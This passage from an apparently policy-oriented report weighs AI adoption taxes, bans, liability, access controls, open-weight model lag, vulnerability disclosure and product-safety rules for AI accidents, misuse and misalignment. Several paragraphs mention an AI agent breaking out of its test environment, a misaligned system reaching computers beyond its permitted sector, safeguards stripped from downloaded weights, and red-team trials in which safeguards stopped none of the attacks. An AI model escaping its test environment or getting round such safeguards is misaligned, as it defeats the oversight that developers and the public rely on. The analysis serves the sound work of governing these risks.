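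Even for accidents, an adoption tax has a serious weakness: it charges careful and careless firms in the same sector the same amount. It therefore affects whether and when firms adopt AI but gives them no reason to test it properly. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of possible AI taxes, argues that in general a corrective tax should fall on something the taxpayer can still reduce. It also warns that firms may treat an AI tax as a fee and carry on as before. A lower rate for firms that pass a safety test would give them a reason to take care, but a government with a good enough test could simply require firms to pass it.

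It is also doubtful that damage from accidents grows in step with quality. Shah and colleagues expect better models to make fewer such mistakes. However, firms may give better models more important work, which would make each remaining mistake more harmful. If the two effects roughly cancel out, the version with fixed damage is the better guide, and it supports much faster adoption. So the case for a long delay is weaker for ordinary accidents than the 40- and 60-year figures imply.

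Misuse fits less well, despite the label. An attacker who wants to shut down a hospital's computers does not pay an adoption tax, and barring AI from hospitals would leave them just as exposed to the attack. A tax on lawful users might reduce developers' income and so delay models that are useful to attackers. But the economic model takes the growth of the technology as given, so it can't be used to estimate the size of this effect. An attacker also needs access to only one capable model, and if its weights are free to download, there is no sale to tax.

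Some kinds of misuse increase with adoption. Criminals can hijack a company's AI agent only if the company has one, and propagandists can exploit an AI system that chooses what people read only if a platform has installed it. Taxes and limits reduce the number of such targets. They supplement direct controls on misuse, and Acemoglu and Lensman note that faster adoption may become optimal if other regulations can prevent misuse. An effective access restriction would therefore justify a lower adoption tax.

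Misalignment is the hardest of the three to cover. Once a model is on sale, a sector limit can keep it away from the most dangerous equipment, such as nuclear weapons, which may reduce the damage a system with the wrong goals can do. But the limit works only if the system acts only in the sectors where it is allowed. An AI agent that an advertising agency uses legally may be able to reach a bank's computers over the internet.

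Neither instrument applies before a model is on sale. While a developer is still testing a model internally, adoption by the rest of the economy is zero, so the damage in the formula is zero too. Yet the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test. A government could instead tax or limit AI development. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on the output customers buy would miss the training of new models, and they suggest taxing hard-to-reverse harms closer to their source. The tax would then fall on the computing or electricity that developers use. Officials can measure these, but they are only loosely related to whether a model has learned the wrong goal.

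*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) proposes taxing misalignment directly. The tax would equal R × M, where R is an AI system's revenue and M is its degree of misalignment on a scale from zero to one. A system that earned $2 billion with a score of 0.1 would owe $200 million. This gives developers the right incentive in principle, but nobody can reliably measure M. If a regulator could, it would probably do better to keep a badly misaligned system off the market than to tax it. An unreleased model would also owe nothing, because it has no revenue.

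### Learning by waiting and learning by using

The case for delay depends on what people learn in the meantime. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) compares lab learning with learning by doing. With lab learning, people find evidence of danger as time passes, however few firms use the technology. With learning by doing, they discover harm only through use, and wider use reveals it sooner.

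A hypothetical example with two periods and no discounting shows why the difference matters. Adopting AI everywhere would bring $1 billion of benefit in each period, but there is a 35% chance that it would also do $3 billion of harm in each. The expected harm is $1.05 billion per period, so a government that expected to learn nothing would not allow full adoption. Now suppose that full adoption would certainly reveal any harm in the first period, and that firms could then stop using AI. The expected loss in the first period is still $50 million, but there is a 65% chance that AI proves safe and brings $1 billion in the second. What people learn from rapid adoption therefore makes it worthwhile, with an overall expected gain of $600 million.

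If firms cannot stop, full adoption loses $50 million in each period. Starting with half the economy is better, because this has an even chance of revealing any harm and leaves only half the economy stuck with it. If no harm appears, everyone else adopts in the second period. This plan is worth $100 million on average. Waiting is better still if laboratory tests have the same even chance of revealing the harm, because the government then avoids both the early losses and the risk of getting stuck. That plan is worth $300 million.

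So the best speed depends on whether adoption is reversible and whether tests can replace experience. Gans thinks tests work best when conditions in the laboratory resemble those outside, as with drugs and many physical products. They work less well when the effect depends on how people respond, as when students who can get AI to write their essays lose motivation. His analysis supports early use with close monitoring where the risk is everyday accidents in businesses that can easily switch the system off. It supports caution where a mistake can't be undone, and a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

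Misalignment complicates the comparison because tests can be dangerous. In both theories, developers can learn safely in the laboratory. But if an AI agent can break out of its test environment, the developer may discover the problem only when the agent harms someone else.

Quiet years are also less reassuring when the technology keeps changing. Acemoglu and Lensman assume there is one fact to discover, whether the new technology is dangerous, so evidence builds up from year to year. But a new generation of models may have learned different goals from the last, or may be the first that can help someone build a weapon.

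Suppose developers replace their models every two years and each generation has a fresh 20% chance of being dangerous. Two quiet years lower this only to about 18%, and the next generation brings it back to 20%. The tax on the sector where δ is 2 would stay between 19% and 21% of output indefinitely, instead of falling to 9% after 20 years. The reality is probably between these two cases, because successive models share much of their training and some of the evidence should carry over. Even so, a regulator should be slower to relax a tax or a limit on AI than on a technology that stays the same.

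### Taxes, bans and liability compared

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, compares a tax on adoption with liability, a ban on adopting a harmful technology, and a ban on research into it. In the model, two technologies compete, either might prove harmful, and scientists choose which to improve. The most interesting case is a technology that does more harm than good in its basic version but would be beneficial on balance if improved.

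For instance, the basic version might be worth $10 million and the improved version $20 million, while each does $15 million of harm. A ban on adoption prevents the harm but removes the incentive to develop the improved version, which would have brought a net gain of $5 million. A tax of $15 million stops firms from using the basic version but leaves the improved one profitable. Gans proves that in this case a tax does at least as well as a ban on adoption, and liability does at least as well as a tax. A ban on research always does worse than a ban on adoption.

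Liability comes first because, Gans assumes, governments can tax a technology only once they know it is harmful. A rival technology that might also be harmful goes untaxed, so firms are too quick to move to it. Liability makes those firms consider harm that may come to light later.

The ranking has important limits. Gans caps damages at the value the technology creates, but assumes that its makers and users are both liable, which courts may not accept. He also calls the idea that a government can impose liability "relatively optimistic". He reports that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also found that liability is the best policy if there is no limit on what firms must pay. That condition is hard to meet when a disaster costs more than the firm owns.

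The case for a ban grows stronger as the harm increases. If each version in the example did $25 million of harm, neither would be worth using, and a government would lose nothing by banning both. Improving the technology wouldn't change this if harm rises in proportion to quality, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, because it would still do more harm than good. A government that expects moderate harm should therefore prefer a tax or liability, and one that expects catastrophic harm has good reason to prefer a ban.

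The poor result for research bans depends on the assumption that only adoption causes harm. If that is true, a ban on adoption would prevent every harm that a ban on research would. But if a model can do damage during its developer's own tests, a limit on training or testing can prevent harm that no adoption rule would.

### What legislators have proposed to tax

Most recent proposals for AI taxes have other aims. Three House Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026, and MLex's *US House Democrats introduce bill to tax AI companies, offset layoffs* (2026) describes its purpose as creating jobs to replace those lost to AI. Large AI companies would pay either 2% of the value of the tokens (small units of text) their models process or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever is greater. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports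 that those rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5% and rise as it increases. A series of dangerous AI failures would not change them.

Other senators' proposals have similar aims. Osmonbekov reports that Ron Wyden wants a new excise tax that would partly help displaced workers, and that Elizabeth Warren has called for a tax based partly on data centres' energy use. Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 package includes a tax on data centres and a duty to give the government access to frontier models before release. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that these are separate proposals.

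U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders has come closest to linking a tax with safety. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would make large AI companies hand over half their shares to a public fund. The bill's main argument is that the public should share in the wealth from AI because AI was built on humanity's collective knowledge. But his office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, also quotes him as saying that Americans need "the ability to slow it down".

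The fund's influence over the companies would come from owning their shares. The tax rate would not provide it, because every company covered would give up the same 50% however safe its models were. The commission managing the fund would place representatives on the companies' boards, and they could object to a dangerous internal test, which an adoption tax would not cover. They would also have to weigh public safety against the other goals the commission must promote, such as worker welfare and the companies' financial health.

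A short search, almost entirely of American proposals, found no government plan for a tax with a rate based on safety. Some academics have argued for using taxes this way. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel (2025) argue that tax policy could be a powerful tool for making AI safer, because companies spend so little on safety compared with capabilities. But much of the recent research concerns the economy. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) contrast the economic risks they address with the capability risks that most safety research studies. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) derives a tax on automation from the customers that businesses lose when their rivals lay off workers.

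This emphasis has practical reasons. Governments depend heavily on taxing wages, which AI may reduce. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* cites an official estimate that the United States will collect $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes in 2026 but only $404 billion from corporate taxes. Officials can also measure unemployment, revenue and electricity use. Faivre and Cen count severe misuse and loss of control among the costs that AI companies impose on others, but they describe estimates of the probability and size of such catastrophes as inherently speculative.

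The revenue from a tax could still help with misuse, accidents and misalignment. Faivre and Cen propose spending some of it on inspectors, audits and incident reporting, much as fees from tobacco companies help pay for tobacco regulation. The US government's 2026 budget allowed up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. A 3% tax on $10 billion of AI revenue would raise $300 million, thirty times as much. But Congress would have to reserve the money for oversight, or it could be spent on other things.

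## Which controls work against deliberate misuse?

Adoption taxes and sector limits do little to stop attackers, so a control on misuse has to interfere with the attack itself. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) divides an attack into stages, called the misuse chain. Someone acquires the means to do harm and uses them, the misuse hurts people, and the authorities then respond. Companies and governments can intervene at each stage.

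### The points of intervention

The earliest option is to limit what a model can do. For example, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2. Governments can also restrict the other things an attacker needs. A recipe for a toxin is harmless until someone makes the toxin, and Anderljung and Hazell think controls on ingredients and laboratory services probably matter more in this case than controls on the AI model.

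A developer can instead leave the ability in the model and limit who may use it. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can check customers' identities, filter their requests and close suspicious accounts. Users who have their own copy of the model can remove these protections, sometimes with very little effort.

Detection and punishment come later. A company that logs what its model produces can help the police trace an attacker, which raises the chance of capture. On Becker's evidence, that deters people more than harsher punishment does. Anderljung and Hazell add that detection works better when attackers don't know how it works, just as speed cameras catch fewer drivers who know where the cameras are.

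Finally, potential victims can make themselves harder to hurt. In 2019 a Harvard student used an early language model to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho, and officials took them seriously until the student confessed. The US government's website for public comments now has a test to keep out automated submissions. The law can encourage such precautions. For example, American cardholders can dispute fraudulent charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in preventing fraud.

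### Blocking misuse without blocking everything else

Almost every control on misuse also obstructs some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and suggest estimating it by multiplying four ratios:

A control on deliberate misuse can be judged by the ratio of the harm it prevents to the value it removes from legitimate use. This ratio is the product of four others: the number of misuses to the number of legitimate uses, the harm per misuse to the value per legitimate use, the share of misuses caught to the share of legitimate uses wrongly caught, and the control's effect on a misuse it catches to its effect on a legitimate use it catches.

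A result above 1 means that the control prevents more harm than it costs in lost benefits.

Suppose a model receives one harmful request for every 1,000 legitimate ones. The harmful request does $5,000 of damage and each legitimate one is worth $10. A filter that stops 80% of harmful requests and 2% of legitimate ones scores 1/1,000 × 500 × 40 × 1, which is 20. For every 1,000 legitimate requests, it prevents $4,000 of harm and blocks $200 of useful work. A cruder filter that stops 26% of harmful requests and 9% of legitimate ones scores about 1.4. Banning the model scores 0.5, because a ban prevents all $5,000 of harm but blocks all $10,000 of useful work.

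The score depends heavily on how common and how damaging the misuse is. If only one request in 100,000 were harmful, even the good filter would score 0.2 and do more harm than good. But if one in 1,000 did $1 million of damage, the ban would score 100. The formula is most useful for everyday misuse, because a company can estimate these numbers. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the score depends almost entirely on a guess about its probability.

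Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to intervene late in the chain, when people know more about what the user is doing. For example, a question about how to break into a network could come from a criminal or from the security team that protects it. They think limits on capabilities are warranted when later measures would not be enough, the harm is large, and the limit can be narrow. Toxins meet these conditions fairly well, since it is hard to protect a whole population from a chemical attack and few people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous results. Fraudulent emails are a poor fit because a model can't easily tell them from marketing messages, and recipients can use spam filters.

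### How much AI helps an attacker

The value of any such limit depends on uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with a model than without it. The largest public experiment on uplift in biology is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They gave 76 of them the internet without AI, and the other 77 the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

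Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions on how to reach them. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. When Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. So AI probably helped a little, but probably did not triple the chance of success. Participants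 in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Only nine people finished the core tasks, too few to determine whether AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They also supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some steps, so the completion rates do not show how likely a real attack is to succeed.

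The trial also cannot show how much uplift the much stronger models of late 2026 would give. In 2025 the models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people have had more practice using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants were also novices. Trained biologists may gain more, because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. The trial is best used as a baseline, and a government that wants to know how much uplift today's models give should pay to repeat it with them.

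It is an even weaker guide to cybersecurity, where an attacker needs no manual skill and the model can do much of the work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the software flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Such tests measure what a model can do by itself, and some leave out the people and tools that would normally defend a network. They may therefore overstate the danger to a well-run bank, but probably not to a small organisation with nobody monitoring its computers.

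### Access controls in practice

AI companies have responded to this progress mainly by restricting access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave companies including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft its unreleased Mythos model so that they could prepare their defences (Nolan, 2026). This effort, Project Glasswing, is an example of staged release, in which defenders get a model before everyone else. The public received a model of the same class, Fable 5, about nine weeks later.

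Anthropic has since turned the arrangement into a permanent trusted-access programme, which gives vetted users a model with fewer safeguards. Todd describes its three tiers in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Defense Access is for people who analyse attacks and check for flaws, and it is open to regional hospitals, town utilities and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Red Team Access is for organisations that test a client's security by attacking it with permission. Specialized Access covers systems such as power grids and aircraft software, and Anthropic and the US government review those applicants together. Members must let Anthropic keep their data to look for misuse, although it plans an option without this condition.

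Anthropic tested the tiers on simulated attacks. Its safeguards stopped the model at the first request in every trial of the ordinary public version, and stopped it in 46 of 50 trials of Defense Access. They stopped none of the 50 trials of Red Team Access, and the model succeeded in 34 of them, the same rate as with no safeguards. On this test, protection in the Red Team tier came entirely from vetting members and monitoring what they do. That is hard to avoid, because an authorised tester and a criminal may make identical requests, differing only in whether the client has given permission.

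Identity checks on ordinary accounts are easier to evade. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories obtained more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stout still thinks policy should concentrate on the companies that provide access, because they see sign-ups, payments and patterns of requests long before a regulator could, and so can prevent misuse at the lowest cost. This is Kraakman's case for gatekeepers, and it is a good argument for requiring checks by law, since a company that loses customers by checking them may otherwise check too little.

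Limiting access to trusted users also raises the question of who should choose them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A company may favour large customers over a small water utility that is easier to attack. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this danger. Governments can also restrict access directly, as the United States did with its June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models.

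### Open-weight models limit how long this works

Access controls are much less effective once a similar model is free to download. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Some open-weight models refuse few harmful requests even before anyone modifies them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or hazardous biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI.

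The protection therefore lasts about as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched an open-weight model's overall score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates the lag for overall ability and for cybersecurity, and AISI tested only cybersecurity.

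| Estimate | Ability measured | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall, best open-weight model | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Overall, best American open-weight model | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Overall, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Raschka's figure may therefore understate how far open-weight models lag. He also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

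AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity had shrunk from the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability, because models now improve faster, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted when discussing another Chinese open-weight model in *On Kimi K3*.

The trade-off calculated above also changes if attackers can switch to a downloaded model. The good filter scored 20 on the assumption that a blocked attacker gives up. If nine in ten blocked attackers do the same damage with an open-weight model instead, the score falls to 2. The cruder filter's score falls to about 0.14, which means legitimate users are hindered for very little protection. A company should therefore review its restrictions as open-weight models catch up with its own, and keep those that still prevent damage.

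### What a few months are worth

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders. It is most useful to organisations, such as large cloud companies, that have early access to the strongest models, staff to act on the results and a quick way to update their software. A hospital with old equipment that it can't easily update gains little from an early warning. In biology, six months is probably too short to build new defences against an engineered disease, though a delay still postpones the danger.

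Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of flaws that its models find in open-source software, which indicates how well cybersecurity defenders have used the time. By 2 November the models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had released fixes for 629, or about 12%.

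In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article in the German trade press, explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 covers every reported flaw for which a fix exists. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. Neither number includes repairs that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners make to their own products. Todd reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in four months, but fewer than half of the partners surveyed disclosed how many they had patched.

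Even the larger number is low compared with the lag. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes. If all 629 fixes by November were for those flaws, maintainers would still have repaired fewer than 40% of them after more than five months, which is most of the head start in cybersecurity. Meanwhile, new reports arrived between six and seven times as fast as new fixes.

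Some of the unfixed reports don't describe real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for every report. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. The share of real flaws that maintainers have fixed is therefore probably higher than 12%, but false reports take up time that maintainers could have spent on real ones.

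A security fix also protects users only after they install it. In October Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. The delay between publishing a fix and installing it has therefore become more dangerous, and producing fixes faster will not help users who install them late.

So far, attackers have exploited few of these flaws. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. Todd cites another VulnCheck count in which attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found by AI, about the usual rate for flaws in general. These counts are reassuring about flaws that defenders find and report, but they can't show how many flaws attackers are finding with AI and keeping to themselves.

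### The case for turning to defence

Some security experts think governments should stop trying to control the models. Bruce Schneier argued after the break-in at Hugging Face that such attempts are futile and that policy should turn to defence. The Berkman Klein Center's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* summarises his argument that other models besides OpenAI's and Anthropic's have dangerous abilities, so any regulation would have to be global, which he thinks looks impossible. He also expects the companies' money to make even national rules in the United States ineffective.

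Western cybersecurity agencies seem to share some of this view. In June 2026 the agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads this as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful offensive abilities from malicious users. Stout adds that open-weight models can also help with defence. Billions of devices need protection, and a small model on each one could screen messages for fraud far more cheaply than a subscription to a leading model.

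Schneier is largely right about cybersecurity over any period longer than the lag. Once attackers can download a model, only defence and the threat of arrest remain. But "futile" is too strong, because defenders can use the months before then to prepare, and staged release gives them more time. The argument is also weaker for biology. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, and nothing comparable exists for human bodies. A biological attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, which gives governments more places to intervene.

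Under a policy of defence, public money would do more good if spent on paying maintainers and helping hospitals and utilities install updates than on more scans for software flaws. AI has made flaws much cheaper to find, and Anthropic itself says the shortage is of people who can check reports and write and deploy the fixes.

Better defences can protect against misalignment as well as misuse. Once an organisation repairs a flaw in its computers, neither a criminal nor a misaligned system can exploit it. But checking customers' identities does not protect against a misaligned model that its own developer is testing.

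## Which controls prevent accidents, and how far does liability reach?

An accident has no attacker to keep out, and the people responsible usually wanted to avoid it. Governments have long dealt with this kind of harm from cars, medicines and aircraft, mostly through product-safety rules backed by victims' right to sue.

### How product-safety rules work

Before a product goes on sale, its maker has to meet technical standards, such as a maximum stopping distance for a car's brakes, and show by testing that the product is safe for its intended use. Once it is on sale, the maker has to report serious incidents, and the regulator can order a recall if the reports reveal a defect. For riskier products, the regulator gives permission in stages. A new drug is tested on a few dozen volunteers, then a few hundred patients, then thousands, and each trial has to go well before the next one starts.

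These measures compensate for one another's weaknesses. Tests miss rare faults, but incident reports reveal some of them once many people use the product. Staged permission limits how many people a fault can hurt before anyone notices it.

The phrase "intended use" is hard to apply to AI. A tester can put a toaster through almost everything its owner is likely to do with it, but nobody can do that with a general-purpose model that answers medical questions, writes software and books flights. Product-safety rules therefore suit AI systems built for one job, such as driving a car or prescribing a cream.

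### Driverless cars and AI prescriptions

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has one of the longest safety records of any such system. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. For every 100 injury crashes that comparable human drivers would have had, Waymo's cars had 18. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the gap is so large that a somewhat different comparison would probably not remove it.

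California nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued service on city streets. Waymo also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one had no fix yet.

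The ban is compatible with the good crash record, because an average over millions of miles mostly reflects ordinary driving, and the closure was an unusual situation that the software handled badly. A human driver who misreads a road closure affects one car, but a fault in shared software may cause the same mistake in every car in the fleet that arrives there. California barred the service only from the setting where the fault had appeared and left the rest running. Shared software also makes recalls easier, because a company can send a correction to every car at once, but its engineers first have to work out what to correct.

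Utah is using staged permission for AI prescribing. In a pilot that began in October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of creams and similar treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

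The number of patients at each stage limits what that stage can show. A common statistical rule is that after n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 patients, about 0.6%. That is probably good enough for acne creams, where most mistakes are mild and reversible, but it would not be enough for a system running a power grid. Showing that such a system fails less than once in 10,000 operations would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

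### High-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies the product-safety approach to AI systems with "high-risk" uses. The Act lists some of these uses, including hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and running electricity supplies. The rest involve AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law, such as medical devices.

A company that provides a high-risk system has to identify and reduce its risks, check the training data for errors and bias, and keep technical records. It has to design the system so that a person can oversee and stop it, and complete a formal assessment before sale. After sale, it has to monitor the system and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted.

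The company's risk assessment must also cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse". In the act, this means using a system in a way its maker did not intend but could have predicted, as when a recruiter treats a rough score as a final decision. Most such cases are accidents in this report's terms.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The start dates are now 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A major reason for the delay was that Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. This is a general weakness of product-safety rules for AI, because a standard can take years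 to write and developers replace their models within months.

The act's basic concepts also come from the sale of goods. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori describes the act as "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts a product on the market. This approach works for a hiring program but is awkward for controlling a model that does damage while its developer is still testing it.

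### Accidents that rules may not prevent

Product-safety rules assume that someone can find and fix a fault. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however carefully people follow the rules.

Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve that should have closed stayed open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had shut, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Other readings made the operators think the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted. Each fault was minor, and the operators' decisions made sense given what they could see.

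Perrow identified two properties that together make such accidents "normal". A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators can't see. It is tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. These properties call for opposite kinds of management, because operators need freedom to improvise when faults combine in strange ways, but must all follow strict procedures immediately when a process moves fast. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can fail or mislead operators, as the warning light did. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict a few other technologies and tolerate the rest.

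Matthijs Maas (2018) applied this argument to AI in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'*. Maas argues that even AI systems built for narrow tasks are often networked and tightly coupled, and operate in unpredictable environments, so a small error can cascade. On 6 May 2010, for example, as simple trading programs reacted to one another, the Dow Jones share index fell about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them within the next 20. AI agents that give one another instructions could interact just as quickly and in many more ways.

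Air travel's safety record is good evidence that Perrow was too pessimistic. He counted flying among the complex and tightly coupled systems, yet fatal airline accidents have become far rarer since 1984, partly because investigators examine crashes closely and airlines share reports of near misses. But aircraft designs stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash stays useful for years, while a lesson about one AI model may not apply to its successor. Where designers can't foresee how the parts of a system will interact, they can still add slack, for example by making an agent wait for approval before it does something irreversible, or by keeping a manual way to run the grid.

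### Liability when the injurer can pay

When an accident happens despite these rules, liability determines who bears the cost. It suits most everyday AI accidents by Shavell's tests. Insurance often covers these accidents, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), although some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies.

Customers also have some influence over developers. A chatbot that invents facts loses business, so its developer has a commercial reason to improve it even if nobody sues. People who never bought the product don't have this influence. Trout therefore distinguishes product accidents, which hurt customers, from non-product accidents, which hurt third parties, and concludes that liability matters more for the latter.

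Developers' ability to pay varies. Trout takes $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay that much, but several start-ups would probably go bankrupt. His figures date from 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. The Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its share sale in November 2026. The leading developers can now pay for a much larger accident, but many smaller companies that build on their models still can't.

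### When a criminal comes between developer and victim

Victims of misuse can rarely collect damages from the criminal, so they may sue the developer instead. The developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm. Courts have traditionally accepted this defence, reasoning that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation between an earlier act and the damage.

In American law, however, a crime does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. This rule appears in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law that US courts often follow. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable for an intruder's attack on a tenant in a hallway. The landlord had known about earlier crimes in the building and had let its security lapse.

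A developer that removes safeguards from a model it knows to be useful for attacks is in a similar position to that landlord. Its own safety tests may prove that it knew, which gives it an incentive to test less. This is one reason to make testing compulsory. The victim also has to show that the model made a difference. A developer could cite evidence like the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than those without it, or point out that the attacker could have downloaded a similar model.

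Lawsuits by several American states are testing how far a developer is responsible for what its users do. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, including over claims that it coached people to hurt or kill themselves or others. Florida's complaint has ten counts, including two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. If a court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, the state could argue that its design was defective, which would shift attention from the user's conduct to the developer's choices.

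Under Europe's new Product Liability Directive, a maker remains fully liable to the victim when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. A company whose AI agent has a security hole therefore can't avoid liability by blaming the hacker who used it. But the victim still has to establish that the product was defective, and a capable model that did what a criminal asked may not be. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

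### Is "it acted on its own" a defence?

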